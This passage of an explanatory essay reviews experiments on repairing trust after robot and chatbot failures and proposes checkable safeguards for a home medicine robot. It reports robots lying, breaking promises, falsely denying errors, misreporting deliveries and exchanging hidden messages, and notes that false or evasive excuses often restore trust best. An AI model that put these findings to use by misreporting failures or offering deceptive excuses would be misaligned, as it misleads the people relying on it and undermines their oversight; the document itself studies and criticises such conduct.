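| Ignorance, apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.21 |
| Ignorance, denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate act, apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.57 | 4.07 |
| Deliberate act, denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 4.45 | 2.82 |

Without a ruling, the applicant was trusted more after apologising if the accusation was ignorance, and after denying it if the accusation was a deliberate act. In Kim and colleagues' explanation, an apology lowers trust by confirming guilt but raises it by signalling that the person means to avoid a repeat. People hold a dishonest act against someone more than a lapse in ability, so admitting ignorance lowers trust less than the prospect of improvement raises it, whereas admitting fraud lowers it more.

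A denial is weak evidence of innocence, and it helps an accused applicant mainly by keeping the manager from being certain of guilt. If the manager initially sees a 50% chance that the applicant is guilty, and believes that all innocent people and 80% of guilty people deny an accusation, the denial should lower that chance only to about 44%.

The applicant's integrity rating was a full point higher when she apologised for her ignorance than when she denied it, but her competence rating was almost the same either way (4.56 and 4.46). In a pilot study with other students, the accusation of ignorance had lowered both ratings. Judging by the pilot, the apology restored her integrity rating to its level before the accusation but left her competence rating about a point lower. An apology for a mistake can evidently reassure people that someone is honest without persuading them that they are competent.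 If the same holds for robots, an apology from the medicine robot would do little to ease the woman's doubts about its gripper.

In the second experiment, applicants who had falsely denied a mistake received an integrity rating of 2.62, about the same as those guilty of deliberate misconduct. The false denial had turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. A medicine robot that denied a real sensor error could likewise make its owner suspect it of deception, when the error alone would only have given her reason to check the tray.

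Falsely denying a deliberate act lowered the applicant's chance of being hired, from 4.07 to 2.82, but students thought no worse of her integrity than if she had confessed. Kim and colleagues warn that this penalty may be too small to deter people from lying. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli and colleagues (2017) studied reactions to a company accused of corruption and found that denial could repair trust better than an apology, even when the evidence against the company was strong.

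### A robot that broke its promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, tested apology and denial with a physical robot. Eighty-two people, aged 18 to 32, each played a ten-round tablet game against a Nao robot called Echo, in which both players scored points by shooting asteroids. Occasionally a player received a power-up and had to choose between scoring points for every asteroid on the screen and immobilising the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds.

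Before the third round, Echo promised not to immobilise the player, but it did so during that round. It exclaimed "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" to half the players, presenting the act as a competence violation, and "Yes! You're immobilized!" to the others, presenting it as an integrity violation. After the round, Echo either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied having pushed the button. In the next round, the player received a power-up and could retaliate. Afterwards, players rated from 1 to 7 their trust in Echo and how far they agreed that it had lied to them.

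| What Echo said | Retaliated at once | Trust in Echo | Agreed that Echo lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button, apology | 14.3% (3 of 21) | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| Wrong button, denial | 28.6% (6 of 21) | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| Gleeful choice, apology | 30.0% (6 of 20) | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Gleeful choice, denial | 60.0% (12 of 20) | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

(Sebo and colleagues do not give the two figures marked "about", but they follow from the other averages.)

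Players who only wanted to win usually had a better option than retaliating. Immobilising Echo was worth about 58 points on average, while shooting all the asteroids was worth about 90. Many of those who retaliated at the first opportunity cited revenge as a reason, and one answered, "I wanted to get Echo back for lying to me".

Of the players who heard Echo's gleeful remark, 45% retaliated at the first opportunity, compared with 21.4% of those who heard about the wrong button. Denial also provoked more retaliation than apology (43.9% against 22%). But the difference between the gleeful and wrong-button groups had disappeared by the players' second and third power-ups. The reported averages imply that about 19% of later choices were retaliatory in the gleeful group, and about 21% in the wrong-button group.

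The gap between the groups didn't last, though one might expect it to if integrity violations are harder to outweigh. Perhaps players who had retaliated once felt they were even. Among those who received an apology, trust after the game was still lower in the gleeful group, so players may also have stopped retaliating without trusting Echo again. Nobody rated their trust between rounds, so the experiment can't show how quickly it recovered.

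The trust ratings only partly match the results for job applicants. After the supposed slip, players trusted Echo significantly more if it apologised than if it denied the act, as Kim and colleagues would predict. After the gleeful choice, they trusted it slightly more if it denied the act, but the difference was not statistically significant. Denial also provoked by far the most retaliation in that case, which looks like the opposite of the job-applicant result.

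However, the applicant denied a rumour that nobody could check, whereas Echo denied something the player had just heard it celebrate. Echo's denial was therefore more like that of an applicant whom an official ruling had found guilty. That applicant's denial also made people less willing to treat her well, but it hardly lowered their ratings of her honesty.

On average, players in every group agreed that Echo had lied, with an overall mean of 5.56. Even those who received an apology and were told that Echo's act was a mistake involving the wrong button averaged 5.05. Some may have disbelieved this explanation, while others may have believed it but still considered a broken promise a lie. The explanation was false, because the researchers had programmed Echo to immobilise the players, and its arm movements only simulated playing.

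Players who heard Echo celebrate and then apologise were the most convinced that it had lied. The apology included the words "I promised I wouldn't, and I did", which confirmed the worst interpretation. Players whose Echo celebrated and then denied everything were less convinced, although the denial was one more falsehood.

Every version of Echo offered either an apology or a denial. The experiment had no group in which Echo said nothing, so it can show which response did better, but not whether any of them raised trust.

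### Seeing a mind in the robot

An apology may work only if the listener thinks the speaker can mean it. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested this with 400 people, who checked boxes that a robot picked in an online virtual warehouse. The robot made no errors with 80 of them. With the rest, it picked three wrong boxes out of ten. After each error it apologised, denied the error, promised to do better or said nothing, depending on the group.

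Before the task, people rated how capable they thought the robot was of intentional agency (planning, reasoning and self-control) and conscious experience (feelings such as regret, fear or pain). Esterwood and Robert expected repairs to work better with people who rated the robot higher on either.

Whether people thought the robot had intentional agency, such as the ability to plan, made little difference to how they responded to apologies, denials and promises. Whether they thought it had conscious experience did affect their response to apologies. For each extra point that people gave the robot for conscious experience, their change in trust after an error and an apology was 0.44 points more favourable. When the robot said nothing, the figure was 0.15, a significant difference (p = .025). For promises, it was close to zero.

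Esterwood and Robert conclude that denials also work better when people think the robot has feelings, though the evidence for this is weaker. The figure for denials (0.32) differed reliably from zero but not from the figure for silence (p = .147). People who saw feelings in the robot may therefore have been more forgiving whether or not it denied the error. Participants could also tell that the denial was false by comparing the serial number on the box with the one on their screen.

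The result for agency leaves open whether suspicion of intent affects repair. In every error the robot picked up the wrong box, which gave people little reason to suspect that it meant to. A person can believe that a robot can plan and still think it picked up the wrong box by accident. To learn whether suspicion changes which repairs work, researchers would have to ask people whether they thought the error itself was deliberate, preferably after an error that benefited the robot or its maker.

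### Repeated failures

Trust may rise after an apology for reasons unrelated to the apology. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, participants trusted a small humanoid robot significantly more after its attempt at repair than just after it had turned against them (p = .01). But every participant received the repair attempt, so some of the rise may have come from the robot behaving better. For this reason, a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert included only studies with a group that received no repair. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that the meta-analysis covered 22 studies and that apologies did not always help.

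Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Sorry, it was my fault* that when a robot had failed through lack of competence, denial did more harm than making no attempt at repair. An apology in which the robot blamed itself worked better than denial, but no better than an apology that blamed something else. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, including after integrity violations. Ethics aside, the advice to deny a deliberate act may therefore not carry over from job applicants to robots.

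Verbal attempts to repair trust lose their effect when a robot keeps failing. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which no repair fully restored people's view of a robot's ability or integrity after three violations. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised with facial expressions and sounds. Afterwards, people felt better about the interaction but only partly regained their belief that the robot was reliable and capable. The share willing to let it try again fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two.

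In the online experiment *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot repeatedly said one thing while its behaviour conveyed another. When it promised to do better and then failed again, people lost more trust in it than when it only apologised.

This makes sense if a broken promise adds a second violation to the first. Suppose the medicine robot misses a delivery, says "It won't happen again" and misses another the next week. Both misses may come from the same faulty sensor. But the woman now also knows that the robot made a promise that neither it nor its maker had grounds to make. A competence violation has given her a reason to doubt the maker's honesty, and repeating the promise would strengthen that doubt. "I'm sorry, and I don't yet know why it happened" would have committed the maker to less.

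*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) tested a chatbot that, unlike these robots, sometimes blamed the user. In the experiment, 512 people read a text conversation in which an AI doctor gave doubtful advice about fish oil, then blamed either its own retrieval of inaccurate information or the user's failure to provide enough information. Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.35 to 3.19 after the bad advice and rose to 3.88 after the repair, recovering about a third of the loss.

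When the chatbot appeared in an ordinary chat window, taking the blame worked better than blaming the user (3.96 against 3.49). When it appeared as a humanlike doctor, blaming the user worked just as well (4.06 against 4.01). Chen and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to forgive something that seems human. Participants only read the conversation, and people may react differently to a robot that blames them in their own home.

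### Apologising for a lie

Most experiments on repair concern errors, or deliberate acts such as Echo's broken promise. *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) studied what a robot can say after deliberately telling a person something false. In an online driving simulation, 341 people took a friend to hospital in an emergency. A robotic assistant warned them it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival, they learned there had been no police.

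The assistant then responded in one of five ways. It admitted the deception and apologised briefly, admitted it and apologised more emotionally, admitted it and explained that it had feared the driver would be reckless while upset, said only that it was sorry, or said nothing about the deception. No response fully restored trust, but the simple "I'm sorry" came closest, even though it did not mention the deception. Among the responses that admitted the deception, the one that gave the reason worked best.

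The bare apology probably worked because it let people assume the assistant had made an error. Drivers who heard a false warning about police could easily blame a faulty sensor, much as rock-paper-scissors players blamed a malfunction when the robot Nico announced the wrong winner. They could be certain the warning was a lie only if the assistant admitted it. The versions that admitted the lie therefore had to repair a breach of integrity, while the bare apology may have had to repair only an apparent lapse in competence.

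The lie was also meant to protect the driver, which would have made the explanation easier to accept. A maker that hid missed deliveries to protect its record could not give such a reason. In Kox and colleagues' simulated military missions, a partner that openly explained it had put speed before safety regained some trust in its ability, but none in its benevolence.

### When the most effective account is false

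These results give a robot's maker a motive to misdescribe what happened. Sebo and colleagues say that denying responsibility can be advantageous, but they question whether designers should let robots do it.

Suppose the medicine robot's maker had programmed it to announce every delivery as a success. When the woman complains, the company blames a bug for the false report. On Danaher's definition, this explanation is a further deception because it is a false signal that serves the company's purposes. It would also lead her to take the wrong precautions, because she would check the tray until the next software update but keep believing the robot's other reassuring messages.

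A defender of the company could reply that a harmless story about a bug would have protected the woman. If the truth made her give up a robot that delivers her heart tablets correctly on most mornings, she might miss more doses than before. This argument has some force if the company has removed the false announcements and she has no other way of getting her tablets. But it lets the company decide how much she should know about its misconduct, and the company profits if she keeps the robot. If the false announcements continue, the story keeps her relying on reports that could leave her without medicine.

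A company that falsely calls a deliberate design a bug may also be found out. A job applicant lies to one employer, but a company sells many copies of the same robot, so a single technician who reads the program can expose the lie to every owner. The company would then appear dishonest about both the design and the explanation. In the experiment with job applicants, those who had falsely denied a mistake ended up looking as dishonest as those who had cheated. Still, Kim and colleagues found that exposure did little further damage to the perceived integrity of people already guilty of a deliberate act, so the risk of exposure may not deter a dishonest company from lying.

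A robot can also misdescribe a fault as a choice. If it says "I'm so sorry, I should have told you" after a sensor error, it implies that it neglected a duty. This may sound humble, but it encourages the owner to blame the robot's persona instead of the company that chose a cheap sensor. Echo's "wrong button" had a similar effect because it suggested a clumsy player when there was only a program. Sebo and colleagues warn that calling a choice a mistake, or a mistake a choice, can mislead people about what a robot can do and what it intends.

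Some explanations are hard to classify as true or false. If the robot learned to report success because the company trained it to earn high ratings, "It was a bug" is partly true, since nobody chose the false reports. But most owners would take it to mean something like a typo in the code, which an update can fix. It would be more accurate to say that the company rewarded the robot for messages that pleased its owners, and that its other messages may have the same fault.

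A machine can also repair trust without explaining why it failed. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026), 132 students invested virtual coins over seven rounds with advice from a chatbot, and the researchers arranged losses in the fourth and sixth. Students whose chatbot talked to them like a friend kept their investments steadier through the losses than those whose chatbot talked to them like a servant, although the friendly manner was no evidence that the next advice would be better.

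Esterwood and Robert raise the same concern about encouraging people to see feelings in a robot. Doing so might make its apologies more effective, but many scholars consider it deceptive because the robot has no feelings. They add that if a robot can't improve at a task, an effective apology will persuade people to trust it when they should not. Such an apology does harm even if it contains no false statement.

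A company that tries out several messages on its customers and keeps whichever raises trust most may well end up with a false or evasive one without intending to, because the experiments suggest that such messages often do well. Researchers who measure only how much trust rises will likewise count a successful excuse as a successful repair. They could instead give the same apology to two groups of users, one whose robot has been properly fixed and one whose robot still has the fault, and let both see what the robot does next. A good repair would leave the first group trusting the robot more than the second.

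An honest message from the medicine robot's maker might read, "Our software announced a delivery every morning, whether or not the robot had made one. We knew this, and we have changed it." Judging by the evidence from job applicants and drivers, this would probably win back less trust than a story about a bug. The woman would be right to withhold some trust, because a company that had lied about the deliveries could also lie about the change. Only evidence that the company does not control could show her that it had told the truth.

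## Designing for each kind of distrust

When an owner finds her tablets still in the tray, she may blame a fault or an intention, and either may be the true cause. Two of the four combinations are mistakes:

| | The cause was a fault | The cause was an intention |
|---|---|---|
| **She blames a fault** | She checks the tray and has the sensor replaced | She has the sensor replaced and goes on believing the robot's other messages |
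| **She blames an intention** | She doubts every message and may give up a robot that only needed a new sensor | She doubts the messages the maker has a stake in and asks for an outside check |

If a user blames a fault for a false report that the robot's maker planned, a repair won't correct it. After a technician fits a new sensor, the program still falsely announces a delivery every morning. The user believes the announcement more than before because she thinks someone has fixed the robot, and the maker has no reason to stop the false reports.

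If she makes the opposite mistake and takes a fault for deception, she may send back a useful robot because of a cheap sensor, and then miss more doses than she did with it. If she keeps it, she may ignore a true warning that her tablets are running out. Even an honest maker will find it hard to help her, because she will see every offer of a repair as a cover-up.

Designers can also misread why users distrust a robot. Kox and colleagues give the example of security robots that patrol car parks to prevent break-ins. People may distrust these robots because surveillance intrudes on their privacy, even if they don't doubt that the robots can spot a thief. A company that responded to such complaints by installing sharper cameras would increase the distrust.

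The woman can protect herself without knowing the cause, though. A tray sensor from her pharmacist would reveal a missed delivery under either explanation. It makes sense to provide such safeguards first, since they work even if the user has misjudged the cause.

### Showing what a robot can and can't do

Someone who doubts a robot's competence needs an accurate picture of its abilities, which may be better or worse than she thinks. A designer can start by telling her the robot's limits. *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, by Malle, Fischer and colleagues, explains why people often get those limits wrong. They expect a robot with one human ability to have the others that usually accompany it in people. But a robot that asks "How are you?" may not understand the answer, and one that tutors a child well may not notice the child choking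 on a toy.

It is therefore most useful for a robot to state the limits that people wouldn't guess from what it does well. The medicine robot talks fluently about its deliveries, so its owner will probably assume it can see the tray. If it can't, it should say so: "My gripper opened at eight, but I can't see whether the box landed."

Some experimental evidence supports telling people what to expect. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) had people supervise an autonomous robot while doing a task of their own, and treated their willingness to get on with that task as a sign of trust. Explaining the robot's expected behaviour beforehand helped counteract the effect of its novelty. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* found that a robot encouraged users to help it by stating its limitations, but not by stating its intentions.

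Malle and colleagues doubt that such statements are enough. People don't read manuals, and a printed warning may not undo the inferences they draw from a robot's eyes, speech and self-propelled movement. In one study Malle and colleagues cite, people took the visual perspective of a very humanlike robot even after hearing that it was a wax figure. A robot that talks about its limits during a task can also make the user suspect that something has gone wrong. Malle and colleagues think such talk would seem more natural from a robot that is still learning, since teachers and pupils often discuss what the pupil can't do yet. The students who forgave the robotic dog for its poor searching had heard that it was still in training.

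A robot can also say how sure it is. This helps only if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 reports made with 90% confidence are true. If only 70 are true, the figure misleads the owner, even though it admits some doubt. The owner can't easily check this herself, because in a month of 30 such reports she should expect about three errors, but one or five would not be unusual. The maker should therefore check it before selling the robot.

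A visible track record is easier to use than a general assurance. "I delivered 57 of the last 60 boxes" is more informative than "I'm very reliable", and it helps further to know that all three failures came on mornings when the box lay on its side. A user then needs to check the tray only on those mornings. Judging by *Trust Interplay*, by Manor, Parush and Erel, a good record may persuade the user that the robot is capable without making her any fonder of it. It may also fail to persuade her that the robot is honest, especially if the robot wrote the record.

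When the robot can't do the job, it has to hand the job to a person. Malle and colleagues describe how this can go wrong in cars that drive themselves most of the time. Once people feel like passengers, they read, chat or fall asleep. If the car then needs a driver, they may not have time to shift their attention, look around, work out what is happening and make a plan before they act. The system's name can encourage people to feel like passengers, since "Autopilot" implies more ability than "Traffic Jam Assist".

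The medicine robot has more time than a car, but the same reasoning applies. It should alert the woman's daughter while there is still time to take the dose, and try someone else if the daughter doesn't answer. The alert also has to include what the robot doesn't know, such as whether the woman has already taken her tablets from a spare box. This is less reassuring than reporting only that the delivery failed, but much safer, because a helpful neighbour might otherwise bring her a second dose. Nobody has tested this procedure with a home medicine robot; it follows from what people need to know to take over.

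### Why a suspected deceiver can't vouch for itself

All of these measures depend on the owner believing what the robot tells her. If she suspects it of deception, she has the same reason to doubt what it says about its limits, its confidence and its track record.

Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the maker hides failures, or odds of 1 to 4. The robot then tells her, "You can rely on my delivery reports." This should barely change her estimate, because a dishonest maker would have its robot say this too. If honest and dishonest makers are equally likely to include the message, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay at 20%. If 95% of dishonest makers include it, against 80% of honest ones, her estimate should rise slightly, to about 23%.

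She can still learn from some of what the robot says, such as an admission of failure, because a robot set up to hide failures would seldom make one. Suppose an honest robot admits 90% of its missed deliveries and a concealing one admits 5%. If the robot says, "I missed this morning's delivery", her estimate of the probability that it is concealing failures should fall from 20% to about 1.4%.

A maker could exploit this by having the robot confess to small failures and hide the serious ones, much as the lamp-like Advisor gave nine good tips before the bad one. If robots that hide failures still admitted half of them, the same confession would lower her estimate only to about 12%. So a confession lowers her estimate most when the robot admits the kind of failure she suspects it of hiding, and when the admission harms the maker.

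Outside evidence avoids much of this guessing. If the pharmacist's sensor records three missed deliveries in a month and the robot admitted all three, she has good evidence that its delivery reports are honest. But a maker that knew about the sensor could switch off the concealment in her home and leave it running everywhere else. The record would then show only that the robot reports truthfully while someone is checking. That is most of what she needs to know about her tablets, but she would learn little from it about the front door.

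### Stated good intentions

In experiments, people are often swayed when a robot professes good intentions, even though such reassurance is worth little. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022), 340 people recruited online read about an autonomous security robot and trusted it more when its described intentions were benevolent than when they were self-protective.

An earlier experiment, *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), used a video of a robot that checked three visitors' credentials and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them, who was working with the researchers. The 320 participants saw versions that differed in the robot's reliability and in which of four intentions it was said to have. Reliability affected both trust and perceived trustworthiness, while the researchers report an effect of stated intent only on perceived trustworthiness. In Mayer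 and colleagues' terms, people may have thought better of the robot without becoming more willing to take a risk on it. The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* also reports that people rated a robot higher for benevolence and integrity when it was said to be willing to sacrifice itself than when it was said to have other intentions.

These results don't refute the argument about reassurance, because the participants had no particular reason to suspect the robot, or whoever described its intentions, of trying to fool them. People who already trust the source treat a stated intention as ordinary information. The comparison was also with a self-protective robot, so either the kind words raised trust or the selfish ones lowered it, or both. A direct test would give people grounds for suspicion, then let them hear the same assurance from either the robot or an independent inspector.

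The effect of a robot's stated intentions also seems to depend on what the robot is free to do. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, report that a benevolent message helps most when the robot has the most freedom to act on it. They imagine a rescue robot that finds a victim, says it wants to help and then drives past because its program doesn't allow it to leave its route. The victim would probably have thought better of the robot if it had said nothing.

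A robot's stated intention can predict its behaviour only if the intention, or whatever corresponds to it in the program, affects what the robot does. If a medicine robot says "Your health comes first" but always returns to its charger at 8:15, even when its user is still in the bathroom, the statement doesn't help her predict what it will do. The maker should either let the robot wait or remove the sentence. However, giving a robot more discretion may worry a user who is already suspicious, since the robot can also use that discretion to do more harm. Lyons and colleagues warn that a robot that claims to share a person's goals must actually work towards them, or the person may conclude that it is trying to exploit them.

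### Explanations people can't check

People also accept explanations they cannot check. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Some fires took both of them to put out. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when the player called. It told half the players "I'm busy" and the others that it had to help someone evacuate the building first. After 30 seconds it came back, and the game went on as before.

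Trust fell sharply at first whether or not the robot explained itself. On a ten-point scale, it dropped from 8.11 to 4.26 among players who heard "I'm busy" and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who heard the reason. By the end of the game it had recovered to 6.21 in the first group and 7.89 in the second, a significant difference (p = .026). Ratings of the robot's integrity and teamwork rose over the game when it had given a reason and fell when it hadn't.

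The robot was telling the truth, but the players never saw the person it was helping. A robot that had wandered off could have given the same reason and presumably regained as much trust. The experiment therefore shows that a reason can restore trust, but not that it makes trust more accurate. It's also hard to separate the effect of the reason from that of the robot's manner, since "I'm busy" is a curt thing to say to someone facing a fire. And the groups barely differed on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points out of 100 without the explanation and by 5.79 with it.

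Webb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot did not follow a person's directions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside factors and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. As with the weak sensor in the military missions, the explanation that worked best was also the one a deceiver would choose.

Designers can have the robot give reasons that users can check. Lyons and colleagues report an experiment in which a robot departed from an operator's plan. When the robot explained what observation had made it change course, ratings of its ability did not fall. An observation at least gives the operator something to look for. If the medicine robot says that a chair blocked the hallway, the woman can go and look, but if it says that it judged a later delivery to be better for her, she has nothing to check.

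### Sensor readings or signs of stress

Explanations can also differ in the kind of thinking they attribute to the robot. In a 2022 experiment, 118 students travelled through a simulated city with a robot that looked for threats along a motorcade route. At each of 24 stops, the robot declared the scene safe or threatening and explained why. For half the students, it cited physical evidence, such as heat from a possible fire or traces of chemicals. For the other half, it cited psychological cues, such as a rise in facial temperature that might indicate stress. The students then rated their confidence in the robot and how likely they were to act on its advice.

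The researchers expected people to trust the physical explanations more, but on average the type of explanation made no difference. Trust depended on whether the robot's verdict matched the scene. It was around 4 out of 5 when the robot judged a run-down street full of angry people to be threatening, or a quiet one to be safe, and about 2.5 when the verdict contradicted what the students could see.

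The kind of explanation did affect which students trusted the robot more. When the robot cited psychological cues, trust was higher among students who had said beforehand that they would rely on a robot partner (r = .44) and among those with more confidence in robots' ability to read people (r = .42). When it cited physical evidence, trust had little relation to either attitude (r = .07 and −.10). Psychological explanations apparently led students to rely on their existing views of robots.

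When the robot called a peaceful-looking scene threatening, students trusted it more if it cited physical evidence. This suggests that physical explanations may be more persuasive when people can't see the evidence themselves, which seems sensible because a person can see whether a crowd looks angry but can't see chemicals. But only one of the 24 scenes combined few signs of danger with a warning, so that scene's details could account for the result.

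Neither explanation gave the students reason to suspect the robot, and the difference between the two was subtle. Students rated how far the robot was making a psychological judgement, averaging 3.24 out of 5 in the psychological group and 2.81 in the physical group. For the medicine robot, the results tentatively support saying "The gripper sensor registered a release at 8:02" rather than "I felt sure you had your tablets". The woman's response to the first would depend less on her general opinion of robots, and a technician could check it against the sensor's raw data.

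### Evidence from outside the robot

If a suspicious user needs evidence that neither the robot nor its maker controls, designers have to make products that let the user get it. The measures below follow from the argument about reassurance, but experiments on trust in robots have not compared them.

The maker should begin by disclosing who can operate the robot and where its data go. A useful notice names the company whose staff can take control, lists what they can see, and says who receives the delivery log and what they gain from it. Guests won't have seen the notice, so they need a signal in the room, such as a spoken announcement when an operator connects. A notice is still a statement from the suspect. It becomes better evidence when it is specific enough for an outsider to catch the maker in a lie. If the company says that no video leaves the house, for example, a technician can measure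 how much data the robot sends, since live video takes up far more than a daily delivery report. (A robot that stored the video and sent it in small pieces could still escape notice.)

If software controls a robot's recording light, a dishonest maker or a hacker can film with the light off, so a dark light proves little. The designer can wire the light into the camera's power supply so the camera can't run without lighting it. An owner can then trust that a dark light means this camera is off, provided the bulb works and someone outside the company has inspected the wiring. The light doesn't show whether a second camera or the microphone is on, or who is watching. A sliding lens cover is cruder, but the owner can see for herself that it works.

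Logs also need safeguards against later editing and false entries. One common technique is to store with each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. If someone later alters an entry, the codes no longer match, and a pharmacist or relative who holds a copy of the latest code can detect the change. This doesn't detect entries that were false when written, such as "delivered at eight" recorded every morning whether or not the robot made the delivery. The log should therefore also include readings from something the robot doesn't control, such as the pharmacist's tray sensor.

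Someone must also be accountable for what the log shows. Lyons and colleagues, writing mainly about military systems, summarise Munn's argument that ethical principles have little effect unless designers, testers and company leaders are accountable for following them, and that outside regulators may have to enforce this. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues list willingness to accept accountability as one sign of a trustworthy party, and call for research into how liability rules should divide the risks.

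A maker's reassurance can become evidence of honesty if the maker has to pay for false reports. Suppose the maker promises $100 for every false delivery report, and the robot misses three deliveries a month. If an honest robot mistakenly reports one miss in ten as a success, the promise costs its maker about $30 a month. A maker whose robot reports every miss as a success would owe $300. Honest makers can therefore afford the promise more easily. If 60% of them offered it and only 10% of dishonest makers did, the offer should lower the woman's suspicion from 20% to 4%. The promise is evidence only if the pharmacist's sensor catches the false reports and a court or regulator makes the company pay.

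### How expressive a robot should be

Expressive behaviour affects both kinds of distrust. It can lead people to expect abilities that the robot lacks, and, as the study of Pepper's gestures suggests, it can make a later error feel like a social slight. Malle and colleagues recommend restrained design, in which a robot's looks and manner suggest only abilities it has, and improvements come in small steps. They contrast Pepper with the Roomba vacuum cleaner, whose makers gradually replaced error beeps with spoken messages and random wandering with simple maps, so owners had little to relearn. Pepper arrived with a face, hands and eyes that followed people, and was marketed as having an "emotional engine", although at the time it had no internal model of emotion. Malle and colleagues would have started with the gaze and added a more human form only once the gaze helped the robot to recognise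 people and take turns in conversation.

Designers have a commercial reason not to make robots restrained. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people solve two puzzles with a small robot that ran without a hidden operator. One version only answered questions and checked in briefly during silences. The other offered help unasked, encouraged people and acknowledged their frustration. Among the 24 people whose conversations worked well enough to analyse, the encouraging robot scored 67 and 77 out of 100 on two trust questionnaires, against 39 and 59 for the neutral one. People also rated it as much more reliable (65 against 40), but they solved the puzzles about equally well with either robot (66% and 60% accuracy, p = .47).

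Some of the extra trust may have been deserved rather than won by charm, because the encouraging robot also gave useful guidance in more of its replies (84% against 68%). A study this small could easily miss a real gain in accuracy. When Heron and Lau included the five people whose speech the robot had mostly failed to recognise, the advantage in trust shrank by about half and was no longer clearly different from zero. Encouragement seems to do little to increase trust in a robot that can't follow what people say.

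More trust in a robot isn't always better. Aroyo and colleagues describe a realistic emergency in which people tended to follow a robot instead of the emergency signs, even though the robot had already malfunctioned. They also cite research in which a robot got people to disclose sensitive information and gamble money. They argue that designers must allow for people's tendency to see minds in machines, and that a robot can deceive through its designers' negligence as well as their intent.

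If a robot gave no social signals, its owner couldn't tell whether it had heard her or where it was about to go. A reasonable rule is to tie each signal to a working function. The robot should nod only when it has matched her words to a request it can carry out, and its eyes should point where its main camera points. If it nods and then does the wrong thing, she learns that it misunderstood her, rather than that its nods mean nothing. This rule is an inference from research on mismatched expectations and needs to be tested directly.

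People may read signals between robots as a plot, as many did when two desk lamps celebrated a player's loss. It is better for robots that work together to say openly what they are doing, as in "I'm asking the vacuum to clear the hallway," than to exchange messages silently. Silent messages could avoid suspicion, but they would also hide things the owner would want to know. For example, the medicine robot might send the vacuum cleaner a list of empty rooms, which the vacuum cleaner's maker then stores. The robots should use the same signal whether things have gone well or badly for her, so that it can't look like a reaction to her misfortune, and they shouldn't celebrate without saying why. She should also be able to read the messages afterwards. The experiment with the lamps didn't test any of these remedies.

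### Matching the response to the symptom

For the medicine robot, a designer or a relative could start from what the owner notices. In the last column, "tested" means an experiment has examined the measure or the effect behind it, usually with a different robot and task. "Inferred" means the recommendation rests on argument.

| Symptom | Likely judgement | Check | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
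| The box is in the tray and the robot admits it | Competence distrust | See whether failures share a cause, such as the position of the box | Repair the gripper, explain its limits and alert a person in time | Explaining expected behaviour: tested. Alerts: inferred |
| The box is in the tray but the robot reports a delivery | Either kind, or both | Compare its reports with the pharmacist's sensor, and have an outsider inspect the program | Rely on the outside sensor until the cause is clear, then repair the fault or hold the maker to account | Inferred |
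| The robot comes late and gives a reason | Suspicion, or doubt about its ability | Look for what it says it observed, such as a blocked hallway | Give specific reasons that the owner can confirm | Giving a reason: tested. Making it checkable: inferred |
| The robot says her health comes first but leaves before she arrives | Suspicion that its concern is false | Find out whether its program allows it to wait | Let it wait, or remove the sentence | Link between stated intent and authority: tested. Remedy: inferred |
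| She can't tell whether someone is watching | Suspicion of the operator or maker | Inspect the wiring of the light, the list of operator sessions and the data sent | Fit a hard-wired light and a lens cover, and announce operators | Inferred |
| Two robots beep together after a missed dose | Suspicion that they are working against her | Read the messages they exchanged | Have them say what they are doing and use the same signal every time | Suspicion after a joint celebration: tested, but not in isolation. Remedy: inferred |
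| She likes the robot and never checks the tray | Too little distrust | Compare her confidence with the outside sensor's record | Show her the record and remove signals that promise too much | Effect of an encouraging manner: tested in a small pilot. Remedy: inferred |
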